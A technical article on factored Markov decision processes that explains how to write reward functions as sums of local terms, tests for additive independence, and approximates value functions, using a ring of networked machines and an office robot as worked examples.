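# Decomposed reward functions in factored Markov decision processes, and the difficulty of designing intermediate rewards

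## States, rewards and values in a factored Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in a world that is partly random. At each time step, an agent sees the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The probability of each possible next state depends on the current state and the action. In a factored MDP, a state assigns values to a list of variables, such as the condition of each machine in a network, and the transition probabilities and reward are built from functions that each depend on only a few of those variables. The reward is often a sum with one term per machine, part or customer.

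In planning, engineers know an MDP's probabilities and compute good behaviour from them. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without this model and improves its behaviour by trial, using the rewards it receives. In both cases, the reward is the only part of the model that separates good behaviour from bad, so whoever writes it decides what the agent will try to do. A reward that is a sum of small terms, each depending on a few variables, is easy to write and takes little computation. Many goals do not have that form. For example, "every machine is working" is a condition on all the machines at once. Designers commonly reward progress toward such a goal with terms that also depend on a few variables each, but the behaviour that collects the most reward for progress is not always the behaviour that best reaches the goal.

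### A ring of machines

Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) use a small example in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) still call it a classic in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*. A system administrator looks after a network of m computers, each either working or failed. In one version, the machines form a one-way ring in which each machine affects the next and machine m affects machine 1. At every time step the administrator may reboot one machine or do nothing, so there are m + 1 possible actions. She receives a fixed amount of money for each working machine, and this amount can safely be set to 1.

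A machine that she reboots works at the next step with certainty. For every other machine, the chance depends on its own condition and on that of the neighbour before it in the ring:

| Neighbour now | Machine now | Probability that the machine works at the next step, without a reboot |
|---|---|---|
| working | working | 0.95 |
| failed | working | 0.475 |
| working | failed | 0.0475 |
| failed | failed | 0.0238 |

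A failed neighbour halves a machine's chance of working at the next step, and the machine's own failure divides it by twenty, so failures spread round the ring and failed machines seldom recover on their own. A working machine lasts 20 steps on average beside a healthy neighbour, but fewer than two beside one that stays down.

This example has all the parts of an MDP. A *state* x describes the system at one moment by listing which machines work and which have failed. An *action* a is one of the administrator's m + 1 choices. The *transition probability* P(x′ | x, a) is the chance that the system moves from state x to state x′ after action a. The *reward function* R(x, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state x, which here is the number of working machines regardless of the action. A *policy* π is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "reboot the lowest-numbered failed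 machine, if there is one".

The Markov assumption is that once the present state is known, the past does not help predict the next one. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) stress in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that this is a property of the model, not of the system. If a machine that had crashed twice this week were more likely to crash again, the table above would be wrong. The modeller could fix it by adding recent history to the state, which would enlarge the set of states.

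### Return, value and the Bellman equation

An administrator who cares only about this step's money has no reason to reboot anything, since the reward now is the same for every action. What distinguishes the actions is their effect on later rewards. The *return* adds these up, with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(x_t, a_t)$$

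where $x_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step t. The discount factor sets the present value of future rewards, as Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains it, and with γ = 0 only the first reward counts. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 twenty steps from now adds about 0.36 to the return. Because γ is below 1 the infinite sum stays finite: four machines that never failed would yield 4 / (1 − 0.95) = 80, a ceiling that no policy can exceed.

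Chance decides which states follow, so two runs of one policy can produce different returns. The *value function* $V_\pi(x)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state x and follows policy π. It satisfies an equation in which the value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next:

$$V_\pi(x) = R(x, \pi(x)) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, \pi(x))\, V_\pi(x')$$

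There is one such equation for every state, all of them linear, and together they determine the values. A closely related function leaves the first action open. The *Q-function* $Q_\pi(x, a)$ is the expected return from taking action a in state x and following π from then on:

$$Q_\pi(x, a) = R(x, a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\, V_\pi(x')$$

The best achievable values, written V\*, obey the same kind of equation with a choice in it. This is the *Bellman equation* for optimal behaviour:

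$$V^*(x) = \max_a \Big[ R(x, a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\, V^*(x') \Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the optimal Q-function, Q\*(x, a). In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q\*. The agent does not need to look further ahead, because V\* already accounts for everything after the next step.

In a ring of four machines, suppose only machine 2 has failed. The current reward is 3 for all five actions. If the administrator does nothing, machines 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.95, 0.0475, 0.475 and 0.95 of working at the next step, according to the table, so the expected next reward is their sum, about 2.42. If she reboots machine 2, it is about 3.38. If she instead reboots machine 3, which is at risk because its neighbour has failed, it is about 2.95. Rebooting machine 2 therefore gives the highest expected reward at the next step. The Bellman equation extends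 the comparison to all later steps by replacing the reward of each possible next state with that state's value.

### From a list of states to a list of variables

The equations above have one unknown per state, and n variables of two values each give 2ⁿ states, or more if the variables have more values. The standard example from Boutilier, Dean and Hanks is an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. Six features describe its world: its location (five values), the tidiness of the laboratory (five values), and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. This gives 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, and each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. In operations research, where the study of MDPs largely developed, an analyst would often build a small state space by hand and leave out whatever seemed irrelevant. Researchers in artificial intelligence could not count on such a model, because they wanted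 automatic methods for users without that expertise.

The ring's state space also grows exponentially with the number of machines. Four machines have 16 states, and a full transition table needs 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 probabilities. Twenty machines have 1,048,576 states, and the table needs about 23 trillion. Guestrin and colleagues report experiments on problems with over 10⁴⁰ states, which is the size of a ring of 133 machines.

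Yet the whole behaviour of the ring followed from a table of four numbers and a rule about reboots. A factored MDP keeps the description at that size. Its states are assignments to *state variables* $X_1, \ldots, X_n$, here one per machine with the value 1 for working and 0 for failed. The next value of each variable depends on the action and on a few current variables, its *parents*. In the ring, the parents of machine i's next condition are machine i itself and machine i − 1. The transition probability is then a product:

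$$P(x' \mid x, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x'_i \mid \text{parents of } X'_i \text{ in } x,\ a)$$

The graph behind this formula is a *dynamic Bayesian network*. It has two layers of nodes, one for the variables now and one for the same variables at the next step, with an arrow from each parent to the variable it influences. Every node in the second layer has a small table like the one for the machines. Guestrin and colleagues trace this kind of network to *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989), which models both cause and effect and the tendency of facts to persist over time. Each action has its own network, though in the ring the network for "reboot machine 2" differs from the one for "do nothing" only in the table for machine 2.

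The product assumes that, given the current state and action, the variables change independently of one another. Arrows inside the second layer can relax this assumption, but they make the model slightly more complicated. In the four-machine state above, the probability that all four work at the next step is 0.95 × 1 × 0.475 × 0.95, or about 0.43, if the administrator reboots machine 2, and only about 0.02 if she does nothing. Each machine needs eight numbers (four combinations of its parents' values, with and without a reboot), so the model stores only 160 for twenty machines, compared with 23 trillion in the full table. Fewer numbers also take less data to estimate, and Schnitzer and colleagues note that learning methods that exploit the factored form often need exponentially fewer samples than methods that treat states as a plain list.

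Factoring does not make the underlying process simpler. *Temporal Properties of Conditional Independence in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) proves that a network over k two-valued variables is equivalent to a Markov chain (an MDP without actions or rewards) with 2ᵏ states, and that any chain can be converted into such a network. The factored description is smaller only because each variable has few parents. If the next condition of one machine depended on all n machines, its table alone would have 2ⁿ rows. The modeller also has to know or learn which variables influence which, as *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) states for the step from an ordinary MDP to a factored one.

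Sometimes a variable has many possible parents but only a few that matter at any given time. Guestrin and colleagues describe a factory cell that anodises metal parts. It may receive parts from any other cell, but while the order is for cylindrical parts, only the cells with a lathe can affect it. The definition that Schnitzer and colleagues use covers such cases because it lets the information relevant to each variable change with the state and the action.

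Guestrin and colleagues credit the idea of representing a large MDP in factored form to *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 1995). The paper's algorithm, structured policy iteration, constructs an optimal policy without listing each state.

The reward can have the same economy. A function's *scope* is the set of state variables that it reads. A *local reward* is a reward function with a small scope, and the *total reward* at a time step is the sum of the local rewards:

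$$R(x, a) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} R_j(x[C_j], a)$$

where $C_j$ is the scope of the j-th local reward and $x[C_j]$ is the part of the state that it reads. The ring has one local reward per machine, equal to $X_i$, with a scope of one variable. Which terms belong in such a sum is a matter of design. Nor does a reward of this form guarantee a value function of the same form, since a failure at one machine can in time affect every other.

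### The intended goal, the task reward and intermediate rewards

The definition of an MDP takes the reward function as given, but in practice a designer writes it. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants to happen. The *task reward* is the written reward that defines success at the task. An *intermediate reward* is a reward for progress that the designer adds to the task reward, or uses in its place, to guide the agent.

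The task reward differs from the goal because goals are hard to write down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this with two reward functions, one representing the designer's true preferences between outcomes and the other an approximation that the agent optimises. Measurement is part of the difficulty. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) give the example of a car passenger who wants few collisions, and they propose measuring peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as a substitute. This is reasonable, but a hard stop that prevents a collision also produces a high reading.

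Intermediate rewards, by contrast, exist to help the agent learn. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on writing rewards with language models, uses a standard formulation in which a fitness function F measures how well a finished policy does the task, while a separate reward function R trains it. If $\pi_R$ is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R, the designer seeks the R that maximises $F(\pi_R)$. *RDA* (2026) uses the same structure, with F replaced by a score for how closely the agent's behaviour matches a text or video instruction. In both formulations, the best R depends on the learning algorithm and need not equal the measure of success. A reward given only when the whole task is complete may measure success accurately but teach an untrained agent very little, because the agent almost never receives it.

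Suppose the machines in the ring jointly run one service, which is available only while all of them work, and the goal is for customers to be able to use it. A natural task reward is 1 at every step at which all machines work and 0 otherwise, a function whose scope is the entire set of variables. A reward of 1 per working machine would then be an intermediate reward. In the original example, that same reward is the task reward, because the administrator earns money for each working machine. Which kind of reward a term is therefore depends on what counts as success, not on the formula alone. Adding intermediate rewards as guidance is usually called reward shaping. In its classical form, one still judges the result by the original objective, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, which treats replacing the task reward as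 a separate case.

The two rewards can rank the same plans differently. Suppose that, for a single step, an agent can choose a safe plan that leaves exactly three of four machines working, or a gamble that leaves all four working half the time and only one working otherwise. A reward of 1 per working machine gives the safe plan 3 and the gamble an average of 2.5. The reward for a running service gives the safe plan 0 and the gamble an average of 0.5, which reverses the order.

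## Writing the total reward as a sum of local rewards

A reward per working machine and a reward for a running service rank the same plans differently because the first is a sum with one term per machine, while the second depends on all four machines jointly. A designer who wants to write a reward as a sum has to find out which variables can have their own terms and which must share a term. The conditions for separating variables come from multiattribute utility theory, the study of preferences over outcomes with many features. Its standard text is Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

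### The four steps

The designer lists the state variables that matter to the goal, groups them into scopes, writes a function for each scope, and puts the functions on one scale. For example, *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier et al.) gives its office robot a reward of this kind.

Six variables describe the robot's world, but the reward depends on only four of them: whether a coffee request is outstanding, whether mail is waiting in the user's box, whether the robot is carrying mail, and how tidy the laboratory is. The reward leaves out the robot's location and whether it is holding coffee because these matter only for what they lead to. A bonus for holding coffee would be an intermediate reward. The value function already accounts for what these variables lead to. Koller and Parr (2013) observe in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* that it generally comes to depend on every variable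 that directly or indirectly influences a reward.

The four variables fall into three scopes:

| Term | Scope | Local reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | outstanding request | −3 if there is one, otherwise 0 |
| Mail | mail in the box, mail with the robot | −2 if either is true, otherwise 0 |
| Tidiness | tidiness level i, from 0 (messiest) to 4 | i − 4 |

The two mail variables share a term because the penalty for undelivered mail is 2 whether the mail is in the box, with the robot, or both. The sizes of the penalties determine how the robot trades one problem against another. Here, an unanswered coffee request is as bad as three degrees of untidiness, so a robot that can fix only one problem at this time step will give up two degrees of tidiness to deliver the coffee. If the designer did not intend that, the third and fourth steps went wrong, even though the form of the sum is right. The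 designer needs to check separately for wrong weights and missing variables.

The robot's total reward is the sum of these three terms. The general formula for such sums, also used in *Partitioned Linear Programming Approximations for MDPs* (Kveton and Hauskrecht, 2012), lets every local reward depend on the action, so a designer can also penalize actions. A local reward that doesn't depend on the action is a special case.

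For the robot, the three local tables hold 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 numbers, while one table over the four variables needs 40. A decision tree, which asks about one variable at a time until it reaches a reward, needs at least 20 leaves, one for each combination of coffee status, mail status and tidiness. The gap widens quickly with more variables. For 40 machines that either work or have failed:

| Form of the reward | Table entries |
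|---|---|
| one table over all machines | 2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776 |
| one term per machine | 40 × 2 = 80 |
| one term per neighbouring pair in the ring | 40 × 4 = 160 |
| one term per pair, neighbours or not | 780 × 4 = 3,120 |

Even the last of these is small. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, recommend a restriction of this sort because they find the general model, which allows scopes of any size, too general to apply easily. For sums whose terms each depend on at most two variables, they give a decomposition that reduces the complexity of optimisation from exponential to quadratic.

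### A test for separate terms

Take two variables with values 0 and 1, and suppose that the reward is a sum of a function of each, f(X₁) + g(X₂). Then R(1,1) + R(0,0) contains f(1), f(0), g(1) and g(0) once each, and so does R(1,0) + R(0,1). The two sums must be equal:

$$R(1,1) + R(0,0) = R(1,0) + R(0,1)$$

Conversely, if the equation is true, the functions f(X₁) = R(X₁, 0) and g(X₂) = R(0, X₂) − R(0, 0) add up to the right reward in all four cases. So two variables can have separate terms exactly when the equation holds. For variables with more values, the designer picks a reference value for each and checks the equation for every combination of the remaining values, which makes 16 equations for two five-valued variables.

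Now suppose that two servers provide the same service and one is enough. The reward is 1 when at least one of them works. On the left side of the test, 1 + 0 = 1. On the right, 1 + 1 = 2. The test fails, and the table shows what goes wrong if the designer ignores this and pays 1 per server:

| Server 1 | Server 2 | Intended reward | X₁ + X₂ | X₁ + X₂ − X₁X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | 1 | 2 | 1 |
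| works | failed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| failed | works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| failed | failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum X₁ + X₂ counts the second server as if it provided a second service. The term −X₁X₂, whose scope includes both variables, subtracts the excess.

Different weights on the two servers would not have solved the problem. For any sum of separate terms, the two sides of the test are equal, while for the intended reward they differ by 1. The errors in the four states must together account for that difference, so at least one error is 0.25 or larger. The sum 0.25 + 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ is wrong by exactly 0.25 in every state, so no other sum has a smaller worst-case error. In general, the smallest worst-case error that separate terms can achieve is a quarter of the gap between the two sides, which helps the designer judge whether a failed test is worth repairing.

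The robot's mail penalty also fails the test, but in the opposite direction. The left side is −2 and the right side is −4, because mail in a second place adds no further penalty. The left side is also larger when two good things are worth more together. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; first published in 1995) gives an example in which being healthy and wealthy has utility 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. Here 5 + 0 exceeds 2 + 1. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) gives a more extreme case, with utilities 9 and 8 when two variables match and 1 and 2 when they do not. The better value of each variable then depends on the value of the other, as with two programs that work only if their versions agree.

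The health and wealth example also shows that a designer can't justify a sum by checking only that more of one thing is always better, whatever the state of the other. The person in the example prefers being healthy whether rich or poor, and always prefers the gamble with the higher chance of health. Bacchus and Grove call this *utility independence*, and they think people are fairly good at such judgements of relevance. But health adds 4 to the utility of a wealthy person and 2 to that of a poor one, and a separate term for health could only add the same amount to both.

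### The test as a claim about gambles

Dividing both sides of the test by two turns it into a comparison of two gambles. In the first, both servers work with probability one half and both are down otherwise. In the second, exactly one server works, and a fair coin toss decides which. Each server works half the time in both gambles. The average reward for the redundant service is 0.5 in the first gamble and 1 in the second, while the sum X₁ + X₂ averages 1 in both.

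In decision theory, a *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a variable's *marginal* is the distribution of that variable alone. Variables are *additively independent* if a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same marginals. This holds exactly when the person's utility is a sum of functions that each depend on one variable. A designer who writes a reward with one term per variable therefore assumes that correlations between the variables do not matter.

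The claim matters in practice because every policy produces a lottery over states at each time step. Under a reward of 1 per working machine, a policy that keeps half of the ring running at all times scores the same as one under which the whole ring is up or down together with equal probability. Scoring them equally is correct for an administrator who bills by the machine, but badly wrong for a hospital that needs at least some machines running at all times.

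Adding up the rewards of separate steps to get the return already involves a similar assumption about time. Apart from discounting, two consecutive steps without service reduce the return by as much as two one-step outages a week apart. If one long outage is worse than separate short ones, the designer has to add a state variable that records whether the service was down at the previous step, and a reward term that depends on it.

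The original form of additive independence requires scopes that do not overlap, so it does not allow terms for neighbouring pairs of machines in a ring, where each machine belongs to two pairs. *Generalized additive independence* allows scopes to overlap. It holds for a collection of scopes if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same joint distribution over the variables within each scope. Peter Fishburn proved in 1967 that this condition holds exactly when the utility is a sum with one term per scope. According to *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014), the name comes from Bacchus and Grove.

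### Choosing scopes for many variables

With more than two variables, the reward function can omit a joint term for a pair only if the pair passes the test at every setting of the other variables. For two machines out of 40, the other machines have 2³⁸ possible settings, too many to check, so in practice the designer has to reason about which other machines could affect the result.

Bacchus and Grove show how to turn the answers into scopes. Draw a point for each variable and join two points if their variables fail the test at some setting of the rest. Every largest possible group of points that are all joined to one another becomes a scope. Suppose, for example, that service A needs server 1 or server 2, that service B needs server 2 or server 3, and that each running service earns 1. Servers 1 and 2 fail the test, and so do servers 2 and 3. Servers 1 and 3 pass, whether server 2 is up or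 down. The scopes are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and the total is

$$R = (X_1 + X_2 - X_1X_2) + (X_2 + X_3 - X_2X_3)$$

The method sometimes groups more variables than necessary. If we add a service C that needs server 1 or server 3, all three pairs fail the test, so the drawing is a triangle and the method returns a single scope of three variables. A sum of three pair terms, one per service, is still exact. The difference in table size is small for two-valued variables, but with ten values per variable, the single table has 1,000 entries and the three pair tables have 300 in total.

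To detect the finer structure, the designer can compare two lotteries that agree on every pair. In one, the number of working servers is odd: all three work, or exactly one does, with the four possibilities equally likely. In the other it is even: exactly two work, or none. Whichever two servers one looks at, each combination of working and failed has probability one quarter in both lotteries. A sum of pair terms must give them the same expected reward:

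$$R(1,1,1) + R(1,0,0) + R(0,1,0) + R(0,0,1)$$
$$= R(1,1,0) + R(1,0,1) + R(0,1,1) + R(0,0,0)$$

The three services pass the test, with 9 on each side. A single service that needs at least one of the three servers fails it, with 4 on the left and 3 on the right, so its reward needs a term that depends on all three. Few people have firm intuitions about lotteries like these. Bacchus and Grove concede that looking for generalized independence directly is probably unreasonable, so they expect the simpler pairwise conditions to remain important.

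### Value rules

A table wastes space on a term that is zero almost everywhere. Guestrin and colleagues use *value rules* instead. A value rule ⟨c : v⟩ consists of a context c, which assigns values to some of the variables, and a number v. The rule adds v to the reward in every state that agrees with c and nothing elsewhere. The variables in c are the rule's scope.

Their example is an agent that builds a house:

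- ⟨Plumbing = done : 100⟩
- ⟨Electricity = done : 100⟩
- ⟨Painting = done : 100⟩
- ⟨Action = plumb : −10⟩

If only the electricity is done and the agent works on the plumbing, two rules apply and the reward is 100 − 10 = 90. A client who has no use for a half-built house would instead want a rule whose context contains all three jobs.

Several rules can apply in the same state, which Guestrin and colleagues see as the advantage of rules over decision trees. Each state leads to exactly one leaf of a tree, so a tree with k leaves can produce at most k different rewards. A set of k rules can produce up to 2ᵏ, one for each combination of rules that apply together. For example, rules worth 100, 200 and 400 can give eight different totals, from 0 to 700.

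The rule ⟨X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 : −1⟩ corrects the reward for the redundant servers. A shorter version gives a constant reward of 1 and adds the rule ⟨X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0 : −1⟩, which cancels that reward in the one bad case. With twenty servers of which one is enough, a constant and a single rule still express the reward, whose full table has 1,048,576 entries. Because the scope of that rule still includes all twenty servers, only a planning method that works directly on rules, such as Guestrin and colleagues' extended algorithms, can benefit from the shorter form.

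### One total, many decompositions

Different sets of local rewards can add up to the same total. If two terms share a variable, the designer can add any function of that variable to one term and subtract it from the other. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, give an example in which this change turns a term's values at two settings of the shared variable from 10 and 5 into 5 and 10, reversing their order, while every outcome keeps the same total utility.

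The same happens with the two services that share server 2. Moving X₂ from the second term to the first gives

$$R = (X_1 + 2X_2 - X_1X_2) + (X_3 - X_2X_3)$$

The new second term, read alone, seems to penalise the agent for keeping server 2 running, because when server 3 works, the term falls from 1 to 0 as server 2 comes up. The total reward contains no such penalty, since the first term rises by at least as much. An agent that maximises the total behaves identically under both versions, but a person who inspects the terms one at a time, to see what the reward encourages or which part of the system earned it, can draw opposite conclusions from the two versions.

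The 40 neighbouring pairs of the ring have 160 table entries, but the total depends on only 81 numbers: one constant, one for each machine and one for each pair. The other 79 degrees of freedom affect only how the total is split into terms. When the terms depend on separate variables, there is much less freedom, because only constants can move between them.

To pick out a single decomposition, Fishburn chooses a default value for every variable and defines the terms by the total reward of particular states. For scopes {1, 2} and {2, 3}, with "failed" (0) as the default, the first term is R(X₁, X₂, 0) and the second is R(0, X₂, X₃) − R(0, X₂, 0). This gives the odd-looking version above, so the rule does not necessarily produce the decomposition that a person would find most natural. A different default or a different order of the terms would give another decomposition.

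### Putting the terms on one scale

Non-uniqueness complicates the fourth step. When every variable has its own term, the designer can score each variable from 0 for its worst value to 1 for its best, and score the values in between by comparing them with gambles. If tidiness level 2 for certain is as good as an even chance of level 4 (the best) or level 0 (the worst), level 2 scores 0.5. The designer then multiplies each score by a weight that reflects how much moving from that variable's worst value to its best matters, compared with the same move in the other variables.

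When scopes overlap, a question about one term has no definite answer until the variables that share a scope with that term's variables are fixed. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore hold them at their defaults. For example, to score the settings of servers 1 and 2, one would ask about them with server 3 failed. They prove that all other variables can then take any values without changing the answer. Only the weights require comparisons of complete outcomes. Each term needs two, or one if the default outcome is also the worst, which is no more than ordinary additive scoring needs.

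Braziunas and Boutilier tested the method on a car-rental problem with 26 variables and about 62 billion possible configurations. They described a customer's preferences with thirteen terms of at most five variables each, which took 378 numbers in total. When the program chose questions by how much each answer could improve the final recommendation, 50 questions about single terms cut the error by at least half, while 100 randomly chosen questions cut it by at most a fifth. The customers were simulated and answered without mistakes, and the program was given the weights and the scope of each term (the variables it covers) in advance. They name methods for finding the scopes as a main task for further work.

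The designer must also choose the zero point of the scale, which is arbitrary in utility theory. In an MDP that runs forever, adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c / (1 − γ) and doesn't change the agent's choices. But the constant matters if the agent can end the task. The robot's rewards are all zero or negative, so a robot that could switch itself off and receive 0 from then on would have a reason to do so. Adding 9 to every reward it receives while on would remove that reason.

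### Rewards that small terms cannot express

Every reward function is trivially a sum of local rewards, because the definition permits a single term that depends on every variable. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) notes that the generalized model covers "flat" functions with no internal structure as well as fully additive ones. A decomposition is useful only if each term depends on few variables, and most functions have no such decomposition. A sum of pairwise terms over 40 binary variables has 821 free parameters, while an arbitrary function of those variables has over a trillion. Designers succeed with such sums because many goals consist of nearly separate concerns.

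The redundant service is a simple goal that cannot be written exactly as a sum of local rewards. The service needs only one of its n servers. No sum of terms is exact if each term leaves out at least one server. The best sum of single-server terms has a worst-case error of (n − 1)/(2n), which is 0.25 for two servers and 0.475 for twenty. With twenty servers, that is hardly better than a constant reward of 0.5, which ignores the servers and has a worst-case error of 0.5. The same figures apply to a goal that needs every part finished.

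Redefining the variables can help. *UCP-Networks* merges variables that interact strongly into one variable whose values are the combinations of the old ones, which is reasonable while the merged groups stay small. Merging twenty servers would produce a variable with over a million values. A new state variable for "the service is available" would let the reward depend on one variable, but that variable depends on all twenty servers, so the large table reappears in the transition model. A chain of helper variables avoids the table. The first records whether server 1 works, and each later one records whether the previous helper is true or the next server works. The first helper has one parent and each later one has two, so no helper's table needs more than four rows, and the reward depends only on the last helper. Every part of the description is now small, but a planner still has to work out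 how all twenty servers affect that last variable.

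## Computing a policy from a known model and a decomposed reward

When the total reward is a sum of local rewards, the value of a fixed policy is the sum of its values for each local reward, though these separate values soon depend on many more variables than the rewards do. Planning for each local reward separately and adding the resulting optimal values does not generally give the optimal value for the total reward.

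### What the value keeps of the sum

Expectations of sums are sums of expectations, so the value function of a fixed policy π splits exactly into one part per local reward:

$$V_\pi(x) = \sum_{j} V_{\pi,j}(x), \qquad V_{\pi,j}(x) = R_j(x, \pi(x)) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, \pi(x))\, V_{\pi,j}(x')$$

(An agent without the model can learn these parts from experience.) However, each part has a much larger scope than its reward. Suppose the administrator of the one-way ring never reboots any machine. Machine 3's current reward depends only on its own state. Its expected reward one step later depends on the current states of machines 2 and 3, and two steps later on those of machines 1, 2 and 3. If machines 2 and 3 are working now, the probability that machine 3 will be working two steps later is 0.88 if machine 1 is working now and 0.67 if it has failed. Each further step adds a machine,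 so the scope covers a ring of m machines after m − 1 steps.

Distant machines matter less. In a ring of 40 machines, the last one enters the scope after 39 steps, when a discount factor of 0.95 has reduced a reward to 14% of its original value. A sum of small functions can therefore often come close to the true value, though it is seldom exact.

Scopes can also widen to include every variable in a single step. If the policy is to reboot the lowest-numbered failed machine, machine 40 is rebooted only if the other 39 work, so its chance of working at the next step depends on the state of every machine in the ring.

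Finding the best policy is also difficult because the administrator can reboot only one machine per step, and that reboot must serve all the reward terms. In a ring of four, suppose machines 2 and 4 have failed. For each machine taken alone, the best action is to reboot it, which makes its expected reward at the next step 1. These maxima add up to 4, but the best single action, rebooting machine 2 or machine 4, gives an expected total of only 2.00. The sum is too high because each maximum uses the one reboot on a different machine. In general, the sum of the best values for the separate local rewards is an upper bound on V\*, and it can be far above it.

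### How hard exact planning is

Three common methods solve MDPs exactly. *Value iteration* starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly replaces them with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. *Policy iteration* alternates between computing the value of the current policy and switching to the actions that look best under that value. *Linear programming* treats the values as unknowns in an optimisation problem with linear constraints. All three work through the states one by one. Szita and Lőrincz (2008) note in *Factored Value Iteration Converges* that one round of value iteration takes on the order of N² steps per action for N states, which comes to about 23 trillion steps across all actions for a ring of 20 machines.

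No algorithm can solve every factored MDP in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of problems thought to be hard has fast solutions. A logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and M conditions, each on three variables, can be written as a factored MDP with small tables. The agent sets one variable per step, with no randomness, and receives a local reward of 1 for each condition that currently holds. If some assignment satisfies every condition, the agent can reach it within n steps and then collect M per step forever, so the optimal value is at least γⁿM / (1 − γ). If no assignment does, the value is at most (M − 1) / (1 − γ). With γ close enough to 1, computing the optimal value is enough to decide whether the puzzle has a solution, which no known method does quickly for all such puzzles.

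The solution may also be too large to write down. Guestrin and colleagues use a problem called Expon, in which n binary variables behave like the digits of a counter and the only reward comes when all of them are 1. States closer to the end of the count are worth more, so the optimal value function has exponentially many different values. Szita and Lőrincz cite Liberatore's proof that a decision tree for a policy may also need exponential size.

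### A value function made of small functions

Guestrin and colleagues therefore look for an approximate value function that is a weighted sum of *basis functions*, each with a small scope:

$$\hat V(x) = \sum_{k} w_k\, h_k(x[C_k])$$

The designer chooses the functions $h_k$, and the algorithm finds the weights $w_k$. For the ring, a simple choice is the constant function 1 plus one function for each machine that equals 1 if the machine works and 0 if it has failed. With twenty machines, the algorithm then computes 21 weights instead of 1,048,576 values.

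To compare actions, the planner needs the expected value of $\hat V$ at the next step. It can compute this for each basis function separately:

$$g_k^a(x) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\, h_k(x'[C_k])$$

This operation is called *backprojection*. The variables outside $C_k$ do not affect $h_k$ and their probabilities add up to 1, so they drop out of the sum over next states, and the result depends only on the parents of the variables in $C_k$. For machine 3's basis function, the backprojection is the probability that machine 3 works at the next step, which is the four-number table for the ring. When machine 2 has failed and machine 3 works, this probability is 0.475 if machine 3 is not rebooted and 1 if it is. The backprojection of a basis function for "machines 2 and 3 both work" depends on machines 1, 2 and 3. With all three working and no reboots, it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

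The approximate Q-function is then a sum of small functions too:

$$\hat Q(x, a) = R(x, a) + \gamma \sum_k w_k\, g_k^a(x)$$

An agent in a known state can evaluate each action's value and take the best action, without writing down a policy for all the other states.

### Finding the weights with a linear program

In its exact form, the linear program has one unknown value per state and asks for the smallest weighted sum of values such that

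$$V(x) \ge R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, V(x') \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ and action } a$$

Any function that meets these constraints is at least as high as V\* everywhere. This is because, as Kveton and Hauskrecht explain, applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to such a function never raises it, and doing so repeatedly brings it down to V\*. Since V\* also meets the constraints, it is the smallest solution. The approximate version replaces V with $\hat V$ and solves for the weights $w_k$. A constant basis function guarantees that a solution exists, because a large enough constant satisfies every constraint. The designer also chooses how much each state counts in the sum to be minimised, which can change the approximate solution but not the exact one.

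The ring of four is small enough to check the result against the exact solution. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 per working machine and equal importance for all 16 states, the linear program gives

$$\hat V(x) = 67.5 + 1.82 \times (\text{number of working machines})$$

| State of the ring | Optimal value | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| all four work | 73.98 | 74.81 |
| one has failed | 71.97 | 72.98 |
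| two neighbours have failed | 68.46 | 71.16 |
| two opposite machines have failed | 66.78 | 71.16 |
| only one works | 64.08 | 69.34 |
| none works | 61.14 | 67.52 |

The approximation is 1% too high when all the machines work and 10% too high when none do. It also gives the two kinds of double failure the same value, because a sum of single-machine functions with equal weights can only count working machines. As a result, the approximate policy makes a mistake when machines 2 and 3 have both failed. It reboots machine 3, which has the smaller chance of recovering without help, while the optimal policy reboots machine 2. Machines 1 and 2 are then likely to be the working pair, and machine 1 protects machine 2. If machine 3 is rebooted instead, the most likely working pair is 1 and 3, each of which has a failed neighbour before it.

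Still, the loss is small. Starting with all machines working, the approximate policy collects 0.4% less reward than the optimal one, and it loses at most 2% from any state if it breaks ties well. A policy depends only on the differences in $\hat V$ between the states that different actions lead to, so errors that shift all of those values equally don't change it. For the same reason, a rough value function can still serve as a potential for intermediate rewards.

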